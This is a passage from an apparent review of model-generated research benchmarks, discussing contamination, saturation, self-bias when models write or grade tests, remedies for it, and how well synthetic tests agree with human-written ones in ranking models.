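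Familiarity with a related paper does not always help. "Conditional Misalignment" had the missing experiments that were hardest for all seven models to predict, even though three of the models had evidently learned who wrote its predecessor.

A safer method is to group papers that share authors, a topic or many references, and to assign each whole group to either training or testing, although the test then covers fewer topics. Using test papers published after all the training papers also helps, but only in combination with grouping, because a follow-up to a training paper could otherwise still end up in the test set.

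### Seminars, private material and new papers

Another option is to avoid papers. For *DeepResearch Arena*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025) transcribed more than 200 academic seminars and used language models to turn the ideas in them into over 10,000 research tasks. They argue that developers rarely train models on seminar videos, so the risk of contamination is low.

The recordings are publicly accessible, however, and researchers often give seminars about work that they have published or soon will. A model may have learned the content from the paper even if its training data didn't include the talk. To check for leakage, Wan and colleagues gave models the first half of a task description and measured how closely their continuations matched the second half. They counted a task as potentially leaked if a combined similarity score, from 0 to 1, exceeded 0.7. This could detect memorised wording,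 but the wording was new because a language model had just written it. A model is more likely to have learned the research itself, which the test would miss.

The benchmark is less exposed in another respect, because it has no fixed answer key and so no hidden finding to remember. One measure compares a report with the sources it cites, and the other uses a checklist that a model writes from the task. The drawback, as with the open-ended tasks in *AutoResearchEval*, is that nobody has worked out what a correct answer would be.

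Benchmark makers disagree about which existing tests are contaminated. Wan and colleagues list *ResearchBench*, a 2025 benchmark that takes its tasks from scientific papers, as being at risk of leakage, while Garikaparthi and colleagues list it as uncontaminated. Both could be right about different models, since papers that were new to one model may be in the training data of the next. Garikaparthi and colleagues also classify *ResearchBench* as a benchmark that its makers cannot readily update, and without new papers it will eventually lose its protection against contamination.

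Private material, such as the fellowship proposals behind *TASTE*, is the strongest protection against both contamination and lookup, but it has to stay private. Testing a company's model through its online service sends the questions to that company, which could keep them. The protection also weakens over time if a proposal leads to a published paper.

The remaining option is to keep adding new papers. This deals with contamination for as long as it continues, but it makes scores less precise. Suppose a benchmark gains 20 tasks a month and the newest model's cutoff was six months ago. Only 120 tasks are safe to use, and a score of 50% on them has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. If the rule is stricter and papers must come out after the model's release, perhaps two months ago, only 40 tasks remain and the margin is about 15 points. The tasks also change from month to month, so a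 fair comparison requires running older models again on the new set. Adding new papers doesn't prevent lookup either, because search engines can find them too.

### Saturation is a different problem

Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks about as saturated as public ones, but this doesn't show that keeping a test private achieves nothing. Saturation concerns how close together the best models' scores are, and contamination concerns what a particular model trained on, so either can happen without the other.

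The saturation index makes this clear. It is

S = exp(−R²),

where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, in standard errors. Imagine two benchmarks with 100 questions each. On the first, which no model has seen, the top five models score between 90% and 91% because they have all mastered the task. Using Akhtar and colleagues' adjustment for test size, S is 0.99, which counts as very high saturation. On the second, one model trained on the answers and scores 95%, while the fifth-best scores 60%. S is then about 0.01, which counts as low. The contaminated benchmark appears to separate the models well, but part of what separates them is who saw the answers.

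Contamination can contribute to saturation if all the leading models train on the same answers and reach similar scores. But developers can also improve their models on a familiar type of question without seeing the test, and hiding the questions does little to prevent this. Akhtar and colleagues think this repeated optimisation helps explain why older benchmarks tend to be more saturated. In their sample, 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though the trend was not statistically significant.

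The comparison of public and private benchmarks is weak evidence even about saturation. It included only four private benchmarks. If two of them were saturated, the 95% interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from 15% to 85%. The study also compared scores at a single point in time, so it did not directly measure how quickly either kind becomes saturated.

Saturation, where scores bunch near the top, may show that models have mastered the task if the test is valid and its questions are new to them. If the source papers were in the training data, the same scores could reflect only memorization of the papers.

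## Does the model that writes the tasks gain an advantage on them?

A model that writes a benchmark may score higher on it than its ability would justify, and this extra score is called self-bias. The model may favour subjects it knows well, word questions in a way it finds easy to follow, or put its own mistakes in the answer key. *TASTE* largely avoided this problem because Opus 4.6 wrote both proposals in every pair. In most benchmarks, though, models carry out the tasks, and the model that wrote them is often among those tested.

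### Measuring self-bias

A high score on its own benchmark doesn't show that a model has an unfair advantage, because the questions may be easy or the model may simply be good. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, allow for both possibilities. They define the self-bias of a model M as

B(M) = s_own / r_own − s_human / r_human,

where s is M's score and r is the average score of a group of reference models on the same benchmark. Dividing by r allows for the difficulty of the questions. Subtracting the same ratio on a benchmark that people wrote allows for M's general ability.

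Suppose a model scores 80 on its own benchmark, where the reference models average 64. Its relative score is 80/64, or 1.25. On a human-written benchmark it scores 70 and the reference models average 61, so its relative score is about 1.15. Its self-bias is the difference, about 0.10. At a relative score of 1.15, it would have scored about 73 on its own benchmark, so the advantage is worth about 7 points.

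*Beyond Reactivity* (2025), which tests whether agents notice and solve problems unprompted, had three models write versions of its data and ran GPT-5 on each. GPT-5's retrieval scores were 0.95 and 0.88 on data from two other GPT models, but 0.56 on data from Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 may have an advantage on data written by its own model family, or Claude may have written harder data. The experiment included no other models for comparison, so it can't show which explanation is right.

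Differences in difficulty can also hide an advantage. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo et al., 2026) had eight models write computer science questions and compared each model family's accuracy on its own questions with its accuracy on the others'. GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on their own questions, but Claude scored 9.1 points lower and Qwen 3.1 points lower. Claude and Qwen also wrote the two hardest sets. But Claude's questions were only about 3 points harder than average, so difficulty probably explains only part of its gap.

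### Where the advantage comes from

Yuan and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write benchmarks in mathematics and language understanding. They then tested each model on all the benchmarks. They used the established benchmarks MATH and MMLU-Pro as the human-written comparison. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

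They then looked for three possible causes by changing one part of a benchmark at a time:

| Cause | How the researchers isolated it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Human questions, with the model's own answers as the key | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
| Question domain | The model's questions, reworded and answered by o3-mini | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
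| Language style | Human questions and answers, with the questions reworded by the model | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |
| Sum of the three | | 0.137 | 0.068 |
| Self-bias measured directly | | 0.103 | 0.058 |

Wrong answers in the key matter most because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If it incorrectly calculates the answer to a probability question as 1/2, it writes 1/2 in the key. When it takes the test, it answers 1/2 again and gains a point, while a better model that gives the correct answer, 1/3, loses one.

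Yuan and colleagues also prove that this helps models on average. Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y to a question. If T models each answer a question using their own label, their expected accuracy is E₁. If a model drawn at random from the same T supplies the label, it is E₂. The difference is

E₁ − E₂ = (1 / 2T²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σᵧ (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))²,

which can't be negative, because it is a sum of squares. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and one model picks the first 80% of the time while another picks it 40% of the time. They match their own labels 60% of the time on average, and a randomly chosen model's labels 52% of the time. The truth doesn't enter into the calculation at all. The result holds for the average, so an individual model can still do better with someone else's labels.

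The percentages in the table are shares of the three causes' sum, which is larger than the self-bias the researchers measured directly. The causes evidently overlap, so the split is only a rough guide. The domain figures also depend on o3-mini, which replaced human annotators because labeling everything by hand would have been impractical. Two of the seven models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, come from the same company as o3-mini. If all three make the same mistakes, some of the wrong-label effect will be counted as domain bias.

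Contamination of the human benchmark can also distort the measure. In the invented example, suppose the model had trained on the human benchmark and scored 76 there instead of 70. Its relative score would be 1.25 on both benchmarks, and it would appear to have no self-bias. If the reference models had trained on it instead and averaged 65, the model's self-bias would appear to be 0.17. A statistical test for contamination flagged two of the seven models on MATH and four on MMLU-Pro.

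This affects the figures for individual models but not the averages of 0.103 and 0.058. The reference scores come from the same seven models, so their relative scores on the human benchmark must average exactly 1, regardless of which models had trained on it.

In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks that involve live software tools, models scored only 0.5 points higher on average on tasks from their own family, but the gap varied widely between models. GLM-5.1 scored 25.5 points higher and GPT-5.4 mini 28.2 points higher, while MiniMax M3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored almost 20 points lower. GLM-5.1 ranked second overall with a score of 50.3, but on tasks that its own family didn't write it scored 46.4, level with the model in third place. Some of these gaps may come from differences in task difficulty, but the ranking near the top clearly depended on which models wrote the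 tasks.

### Writing the test and grading it

Open-ended tasks add another source of bias, because a model often grades the answers. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) separates the effects of writing and grading in machine translation. Most of the results are for translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each language, and all three models translated them.

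Their definition of self-bias uses ranks and needs no human benchmark. It is a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two models' tests. First place is rank 1, so a negative number means that the model favours itself. The table drops the minus signs and gives the number of places gained:

| What the model does | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
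| Writes the texts, and an independent scoring system grades | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Grades translations of human-written texts | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Writes the texts and grades | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

For all three models, writing and grading together produced significantly more bias than writing alone, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the two effects compound. Only Claude's results look like clear compounding, because for Gemini and GPT-4.1, grading alone produced more bias than the combination did. The grading test used different texts, however, so its results aren't strictly comparable with the others.

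The combined bias was large enough to change the winner. Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude each ranked first on its own translation test. On Gemini's test, Gemini had an average rank of 1.22, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 1.53 and Claude at 1.56.

Other models are an imperfect standard for measuring self-preference because they have biases of their own. Suppose three models are equally good, but only Claude judges fairly. Claude ranks all three at 2, while each of the others ranks itself first and ties the remaining two at 2.5. Claude then appears to favour itself by half a place, because it ranks itself at 2 and the others rank it at 2.5. The writing-only test avoids this problem in its grading by using an independent scoring system, and the bias there was smaller but still present.

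Models may be better at translating their own texts partly because each writes in a distinctive way. Xu and colleagues found that each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled other models' texts, even when the topics differed. In Bemba and Aymara, in which the models are less proficient, the writing sometimes broke down completely. About 22% of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrase over and over. One Aymara text about mobile phones repeats the word "lurawinak" dozens of times, and Gemini sensibly translated the whole string as "various other activities". Gemini was somewhat better than the other models at handling the faults in its own texts.

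More varied texts reduced the bias. The researchers measured how closely each text resembled the same model's other texts, then compared the 50 most distinctive with the 50 least distinctive. With independent grading, the more distinctive set reduced Gemini's bias from 0.24 to 0.17 places and GPT-4.1's from 0.30 to 0.20, and eliminated Claude's. Varied texts can't stop a grader from preferring its own translations, and the results were mixed when the models also graded. Gemini's bias fell more than it had with independent grading, from 0.40 to 0.25 places, but Claude's fell only from 0.69 to 0.60 and GPT-4.1's hardly changed.

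Most derived prompts are in English, which should reduce the advantage. When the three models wrote and graded general chatbot prompts in English, Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias. But GPT-4.1 gained about 0.2 places in English, nearly the same as in Bemba, so using a language the models know well doesn't always remove the advantage.

Research on search engines shows how easily the effects of a model writing queries can be confused with the effects of it grading results. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) found no clear sign that queries written by GPT-4 favoured systems built on GPT-4. Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, reported that such queries did favour those systems, but only 18 of their 82 queries came from GPT-4. Their statistical model tests whether GPT-4 favours GPT-based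 systems when it grades, and finds a small effect on one of two measures. It has no term for whether GPT-4's queries favour those systems, so they based that claim on comparing plots.

### Remedies

Yuan and colleagues use several generator models to offset one another's biases. Their method has four steps:

1. Pool the topics. Each model lists attributes that questions could have, such as the topic or the number of reasoning steps. Each model then merges everyone's lists and writes its questions from the merged version, which reduces domain bias.
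2. Paraphrase across models. A randomly chosen model rewords each question without changing its meaning, so that the questions no longer have one model's style.
3. Calibrate the labels. Every model answers every question. The question's original writer reads the answers and the reasoning behind them, then decides on the final label.
4. Combine the benchmarks. The final test draws more questions from the benchmarks that seem least biased.

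The fourth step is difficult because nobody knows which benchmarks are least biased, since there may be no human benchmark to compare them with. The method first gives them all equal weight and calculates each model's average score across them. It then measures how well the scores on each benchmark correlate with these averages, and weights each benchmark in proportion to its correlation. If three benchmarks had correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, they would supply 45, 40 and 15 questions to a test of 100. The new weights change the averages, so the method repeats the calculation until the weights settle.

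This method gives more weight to benchmarks that agree with the majority, so if most of the generator models share a bias, the benchmarks that contain it will receive more weight. Using models from different companies reduces the risk, though the models may still have trained on much of the same text.

The results in mathematics show how much each part contributes:

| Version of the benchmark | Self-bias | Correlation with the human benchmark |
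|---|---|---|
| One generator model, no remedies | 0.121 | 0.79 |
| With steps 1 to 3 | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| Several benchmarks combined equally | 0.022 | 0.92 |
| Several benchmarks combined with weights | 0.014 | 0.94 |

With the method, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009 across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, and the correlation with human benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. Agreement with human-written tests depends on much more than self-bias, however, and most of the models used to calculate these correlations may have written none of the questions. The method uses about 30% more tokens, the units of text that determine the cost of running a model.

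Label calibration does surprisingly little to reduce self-bias, given that wrong labels were the largest cause. On its own, it reduced self-bias in mathematics only from 0.121 to 0.111. One likely reason is that the model that made the original mistake also makes the final decision. Measured with o3-mini, calibration raised the share of correct labels only from 87.7% to 89.2%.

Most of the improvement comes from combining benchmarks, and much of that is dilution. A model that writes a third of the questions has an advantage on only a third of the test. Dividing 0.100 by three gives 0.033, close to the 0.031 the researchers measured with three generator models. With seven models, the figure fell to 0.008. The weights hardly helped with three models because the method had too little information to identify the biased benchmarks.

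Splitting the question writing among several models is fair to those models, since each has a similar advantage. A model that wrote none of the questions, as is usual for a new model, could still be at a small disadvantage.

*DynamicMCPBench* takes an easier approach and publishes a second ranking that scores each model without the tasks written by its own family. This removes the direct advantage, but each family is then scored on a different set of tasks, and some sets may be harder than others. Comparing two models only on tasks that neither family wrote would avoid this problem.

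### When the answers come from a paper

Deriving tasks from papers should remove much of the wrong-label bias, because the answers come from the original researchers and the generator model has less opportunity to put its own mistakes in the answer key. This is an inference from results on ordinary questions, and the size of the benefit is uncertain. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics results, the remaining bias is 0.045 if the domain and style effects are added together, but only 0.011 if the wrong-label effect is subtracted from the total. If similar figures applied to research tasks, a generator model would gain between about half a point and 2 points on a benchmark where the average score is 50.

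Some wrong labels would probably remain in the answer key, and some could favor the model that wrote it. "Lost in the Middle" reports that accuracy falls as the relevant information moves from the start of the context to the middle, then recovers near the end. A model that would predict a steady fall might leave the recovery out of the key. When the same model takes the test, it may well predict a steady fall and get full marks. Random errors should give it little advantage, because a misreading helps the model only if it matches what the model would have predicted without the paper.

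Evidence from other tests with source-based answers suggests that models don't gain an advantage on tasks they write. *MentalBench* (2026), which bases its questions on a manual of psychiatric diagnosis, had GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 each generate part of the data and take the whole test. Each model's scores on the three parts differed by no more than 2 points. Relative to the three models' average, each model did slightly worse on its own part than on the others.

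The answer key also helps with grading. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answer 24 open-ended exam questions and grade the answers, using scoring guides taken from the exam papers. Neither model favoured its own family. On a subset of the questions, Lin removed the detailed criteria but kept the official answer, and the grades hardly changed. Removing the official answer as well raised scores by 7% of full marks and lowered the graders' reliability from 0.89 to 0.63, on a scale where 1 means the graders are interchangeable.

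Graders can more easily favour their own answers when there is no official answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, every model ranked its own answers higher than the other graders did, by an average of 1.22 places. A rubric doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that one small Gemma model overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points on HealthBench, a medical benchmark that uses rubrics. Llama models showed no strong preference, and bias was lower on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify.

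The paper-derived benchmarks therefore differ in how exposed they are:

| Benchmark | Where the answers come from | How the generator model could still gain |
|---|---|---|
| *ReportBench* | The survey's own reference list | Its wording and its choice of subtopics |
| *FIRE-Bench* | A figure or table and the text that describes it | Its choice of question, and any favouritism when a related model matches the claims |
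| *Idea2Plan* | A plan that o4-mini reconstructs from the paper | Its wording, its idea of a good plan, and its grading |

*Idea2Plan* is the most exposed, because o4-mini is also one of the models tested. The benchmark's rubric is meant to contain only what any good plan would need, but a model chose those items. If o4-mini tends to treat a comparison of several models as part of any good plan, that comparison may end up in the rubric even if the paper barely mentions it, and o4-mini's own plans will usually include one.

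Benchmark designers can limit the generator model's influence by giving it less to write. *SOMA* (2026), which tests how well models understand human movement in video, has Gemini 2.5 Flash fill in fixed question templates. The right and wrong answer options come from existing annotations. *AutoResearchEval* also uses a template for most of each prompt, but a model still describes the background and the open problem. A template reduces differences in style but doesn't determine which problem the model picks.

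*DRBench Pro* provides the closest direct test, although its tasks come from Wikipedia articles and not from papers. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the questions and rubrics, and Claude Opus 5 came first. To check whether this was an advantage, the researchers had Kimi K2.6, from another company, rebuild ten of the tasks from the same starting articles:

| Tested model | Average score on Claude's tasks | Average score on Kimi's tasks |
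|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.8 | 40.2 |
| Grok 4.5 | 51.3 | 37.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.7 | 34.2 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 44.1 | 25.8 |

Claude's lead over Grok fell from 5.6 points on tasks written by a Claude model to 2.6 on tasks written by Kimi, which suggests some self-bias. But the ratio of Claude's score to the average of the other three models rose from 1.20 to 1.23, because Sonar did so badly on Kimi's tasks. Without Sonar, the ratio fell from 1.16 to 1.12. With only ten tasks and three competitors, one model's results can reverse the conclusion. Claude probably deserved first place among these four, but the experiment can't show how much it benefited from having a model in its own family write the tasks.

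A better test for derived prompts would have two models, A and B, each write prompts from the same papers, with the same answer key, and then attempt both sets. Suppose A scores 60 and B scores 50 on A's prompts, while A scores 55 and B scores 53 on B's prompts. A's lead is 10 points on its own prompts and 2 points on B's. The 8-point difference means that writing the prompts raises a model's score by about 4 points on average. Keeping the papers and the key the same would rule out most other explanations, but the study would have to be large. If one model succeeds where the other fails on about three tasks in ten, it would need roughly 700 papers for an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small.

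## Do model-written tasks measure the same thing as human-written ones?

A benchmark can be fair to every model and still test the wrong ability. To check for this, researchers usually take a human-written benchmark, have a language model write a version from similar source material, and run the same models on both.

If average scores differ between the two versions, one is harder. A change in how the models rank matters more to most users, because people mainly use benchmarks to choose between models.

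### Measuring agreement

Three statistics are common, and all of them run from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores on the two versions follow a straight line. Spearman correlation does the same calculation with each model's rank in place of its score. Kendall's tau compares the models two at a time:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2),

where n is the number of models, C is the number of pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders.

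A Spearman correlation from one study can't be compared directly with a Kendall correlation from another, because the two measures can give different values for the same rankings. Suppose a human-written test ranks five models V, W, X, Y, Z, and a model-written version ranks them W, V, X, Z, Y. Five models make ten pairs, of which eight agree and two disagree, so Kendall's τ is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Four models moved by one place, so this is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

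With so few models, τ would reach 0.6 or more about 12% of the time even if the second ranking were random.

None of the three statistics detects a uniform change in difficulty. If every model scored 20 points higher on the model-written version, all three would equal 1.

### Valid questions that are too easy

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two reading tests. DROP tests reasoning about quantities in a passage, and CondaQA tests whether a model understands what a negation implies. CondaQA also includes edited versions of its passages. In one original passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions but spares a guitar and a car. In an edited version, the fire destroys the guitar too, which changes the answer to whether he could still play it. The four versions of a passage form a "bundle"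 with each question, and a model gets credit only if it answers the question correctly for all four.

After several rounds of refining the prompts, 88.7% of the generated DROP questions and 72.8% of the CondaQA questions met the original guidelines for human writers. Sixteen language-technology researchers then compared generated and human items. They preferred the generated ones more often in five of six categories, though in some by very little. Finally, Gill and colleagues ran five models on items they considered valid:

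| Model | DROP, human | DROP, generated | CondaQA bundles, human | CondaQA bundles, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 41.9 | 52.3 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 37.2 | 47.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 39.5 | 38.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 51.2 | 36.4 |

On DROP, scores rose by an average of 21 points and the models' ranking stayed the same, so τ is 1. On the CondaQA bundles, Llama fell from first place to last, and τ is about −0.3.

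Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't yet reliably replace human ones, even for ranking models. The CondaQA evidence is weak. The percentages correspond to 43 human bundles and 44 generated ones, and GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo are one bundle apart on each version. Llama went from 9 points ahead of o3-mini on the human version to 16 points behind on the generated one. If the results are independent, that 25-point change has a margin of error of about 29 points. The order also changed on CondaQA's individual questions, so the disagreement may well be real, but this experiment is too small to establish it. Self-bias could also contribute, since all three OpenAI models did better on the bundles that GPT-4-Turbo wrote and the other two models did worse, although Llama gained the most on DROP.

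The change in difficulty on DROP is much clearer. Faults in the human-written questions can't explain most of it, because people score 96.4 on the original DROP. Differences in selection may explain some of it. The original writers had to produce questions that an older reading model couldn't answer, and GPT-4-Turbo didn't have to. Gill and colleagues also kept a generated question only if at least two of three people gave the same answer, which probably excluded some hard ones.

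Their explanation is that GPT-4-Turbo followed the guidelines closely and wrote simple items, while human writers interpreted the guidelines in their own ways and wrote more creatively. The researchers who compared items judged how well each one followed the guidelines, so they favored the simplicity that made the test easy. In *CHIMERA* (2026), two model judges also ranked generated mathematics and physics problems above problems from HLE, a human-written exam, but their ratings don't show how often other models could solve the generated problems.

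Generator models may also be poor at recognising difficulty. Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, asked language models to predict the difficulty of questions in a large reading and writing test. All the models struggled to identify the hard questions, and GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. A model with this weakness can't be relied on to write a hard question when prompted to.

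Generated items aren't always easier. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) tested 13 models on 27 natural and 282 synthetic cases of conflicting information. The models recognised 36.0% of the natural conflicts and 32.2% of the synthetic ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 27 natural cases, that is weak evidence that the two kinds are equally hard. The models' answers were less faithful on the synthetic cases (0.68 compared with 0.83).

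### Ranking settings and ranking models

Whether a generated test preserves the ranking from a human-written test depends partly on what is being ranked. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which search a set of documents and pass the best extracts to a language model that writes an answer. The study used two public question sets based on Wikipedia and two sets of real users' questions from the software company Pega. For each set, it compared about 100 human-written questions with 100 that GPT-4o wrote from the documents.

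In the first experiment, the researchers kept the language model the same and varied the search settings. The system could pass on up to one, five or ten extracts, or always ten, however poor the match. These four settings ranked similarly on human and generated questions. Averaged over the four sets, τ was 0.84 when they scored answers with BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, and 0.67 when they scored similarity in meaning.

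One measure, which checks whether the most relevant extracts come first, had an average τ of only 0.08. GPT-4o wrote each question from a single document, so the top extract was usually enough to answer it. Questions in most of the human sets often needed more than one extract, and the one-extract setting did clearly worse on them.

The second experiment fixed the search settings and varied the language model, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model. This time the rankings differed substantially. Several combinations of question set and measure gave low or negative values of τ, so some comparisons between models were reversed.

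Question style is one likely reason. A human-written question in one set asks how many state parks Virginia has, and the reference answer gives both the original number and a later one. A question GPT-4o wrote for the same set asks which award a named actor won at a named film festival in 2009. Language models can answer the first with a single number or an account of how it changed, but the second allows little variation. Van Elburg and colleagues also point out that GPT-4o may have had an advantage on questions it wrote.

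Some of the disagreement may also come from the human benchmark. For the two Pega sets, experts made the reference answers by checking and editing the output of an existing RAG system, which could give models with a similar style an advantage.

Both experiments ranked very few systems. With four settings, swapping two neighbours lowers τ from 1 to 0.67, and a random order would score 0.67 or higher one time in six. The first result is persuasive mainly because it recurs across question sets and measures.

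Rahmani and colleagues ranked a larger group of 35 search systems. People wrote 51 of the queries, and GPT-4 and an older model called T5 wrote the other 31. Both people and GPT-4 judged each search result's relevance on a scale from 0 to 3.

Systems generally scored higher on the synthetic queries. The researchers used NDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant results appear near the top. Their statistical model estimates that queries from GPT-4 raised NDCG by about 0.06 when humans judged the results. Having GPT-4 judge the results raised NDCG more, by around 0.2, though the amount depends on the query and the system. GPT-4 often gave a relevance score of 1 to passages that people considered irrelevant.

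The ranking of the systems changed less, with moderate to high values of τ. Rahmani and colleagues therefore consider synthetic queries and judgements riskier for measuring how good a search system is than for comparing systems. This conclusion is reasonable for their data, but the data come from one collection, and 31 synthetic queries are too few to show small changes in ranking.

### Questions that come from documents

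Majurski and Matuszek (2025) report the most encouraging results in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*. They sampled 100 passages from each of 12 reading datasets and had 13 language models write questions from the passages. The models then answered both the generated questions and the datasets' human-written ones without seeing the passages.

Combining the questions from five of the generator models gave a Pearson correlation of 0.743 between scores on the generated and human-written questions. Each data point was one model's score on one dataset. When the researchers ranked the models by their average score across datasets, the Spearman correlation was 0.907 for multiple-choice questions and 0.610 for open-ended ones. The gap between the formats is uncertain because, with 13 models, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.7 to 0.97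 for multiple choice and 0.1 to 0.9 for open-ended. But multiple-choice questions also correlated better for ten of the 13 generator models individually, and the three exceptions were all small models.

Benchmarks made from papers mostly use open-ended tasks, so the lower figure is the more relevant one.

The choice of generator model made a large difference. GPT-4.1 mini wrote such long and detailed multiple-choice questions that nearly every model scored close to 100%. The Pearson correlation with scores on the human-written questions fell to 0.276, but the Spearman correlation was 0.753. Tiny differences in score can preserve much of the models' ranking, but with this test it would be hard to tell whether the gap between two models was real.

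Many of the "human" questions in this study, such as "What day was the game played on?", depended on a passage, so Llama 4 Maverick rewrote them to make sense without it. It also wrote the wrong answer options for the multiple-choice version. Questions that Llama 4 Maverick generated itself had the highest multiple-choice rank correlation with the human ones, 0.923, possibly because the two sets shared its style. However, rewriting the human questions with other models changed the results very little, so shared style is unlikely to be the main reason.

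Majurski and Matuszek avoided this problem in a second test by having another model write questions from six free textbooks. They compared the results with those for the matching subjects in MMLU-Pro, an established benchmark. The correlations were 0.78 (Pearson) and 0.83 (Spearman), even though the two sets of questions covered different topics within each subject. The researchers still don't consider the method suitable for the most capable models.

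### Why the results differ

The wording and subject of the questions affect the ranking of different language models more than the ranking of search settings for a single model. Language models differ in what they know, how they write and when they decline to answer. Changing the search settings mostly changes how much information the model gets, and more information helps with almost any question.

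The correlation also depends on how much the models differ in ability. Majurski and Matuszek tested models ranging from a Llama with 3 billion parameters to o4-mini. Nearly any sensible test would rank o4-mini above that Llama, and every such easy comparison raises the correlation.

Results are much worse for models closer to the frontier. In *EvalBuilder*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 16 hours to build a cheap substitute for one of two expensive coding benchmarks. Each agent knew the real scores of seven recent models and could test its questions on them. The researchers then used each finished test to rank those seven models and three others. Five agents attempted both benchmarks, and their tests put between 41% and 69% of model pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Ignoring ties, that is a τ between about −0.2 and 0.4.

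One test from DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly ordered 70% of the pairs among models the agent had worked with, but only 3 of the 22 pairs that included a new model. Another test's scores were within 3 points of the real ones on average, yet it put only 43% of pairs in the right order. Small errors can change the ranking when models have similar scores. The models' range of ability is one possible explanation, but Zhu and colleagues also compared short questions with long coding tasks, which may call for different skills.

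A source document helps by giving the generator model a subject and a reliable answer. But it can't be why Majurski and Matuszek got better results than the other studies, because GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o also wrote their questions from documents. Zheng and colleagues instead gave their generator models a structured summary of each subject. The resulting tests preserved the order of ten or more models much better in some subjects than in others. Generator models that wrote more faulty questions tended to write questions that were worse at separating strong models from weak ones, with a correlation of −0.62. That figure comes from only six generator models, so the true relationship could be much weaker.

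The number of systems tested affects how reliable the correlation is. For *SHELF*, Bommarito (2026) had language models write 62,899 documents for testing library tasks, such as sorting documents by subject. The tested systems were embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers that a computer can compare. In an early run with nine similar models, the rankings on two of the tasks had a correlation of 0.45. With all 24 models, the correlation was 0.815.

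Bommarito also compared the generated documents with human-written ones. When the 24 models sorted texts by subject, their ranking on the generated documents had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with their ranking on passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books, and 0.77 with their ranking on university catalogue records. Dropping three weak models lowered the second figure to 0.66. The scores themselves were not comparable. A simple classifier, trained and tested on each kind of text in turn, scored 0.88 on the generated documents but 0.51 on the books and 0.56 on the catalogue records.

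### Disorder among the best

A high correlation over a wide range can hide complete disagreement about the leading systems. Pan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *PaperScout*, provide an example, although they were testing their own literature-search agent and not comparing benchmarks. They ran eight systems on 50 real queries from researchers and on 112 synthetic queries built from conference papers. F1 combines precision and recall:

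| System | F1, real queries | F1, paper-derived queries |
|---|---|---|
| PaperScout | 0.441 | 0.134 |
| PaperScout with Qwen3-Max | 0.427 | 0.115 |
| PaSa | 0.417 | 0.129 |
| PaperScout before training | 0.411 | 0.128 |
| SPAR | 0.408 | 0.131 |
| Google Search with a rewritten query | 0.077 | 0.019 |
| Google Search | 0.074 | 0.017 |
| Google Scholar | 0.064 | 0.011 |

The agreement between the two columns depends on which systems are included:

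| Correlation | All eight systems | Top five |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Spearman | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Kendall | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The two sets of queries rank 23 of the 28 pairs of systems in the same order, but 18 of those 23 pairs include at least one of the three ordinary search engines. Among the five agents, the order matches for only five of the ten pairs. The Pearson correlation of 0.99 mostly reflects the agents' lead over ordinary search, so it doesn't show that the paper-derived queries can identify the best agent.

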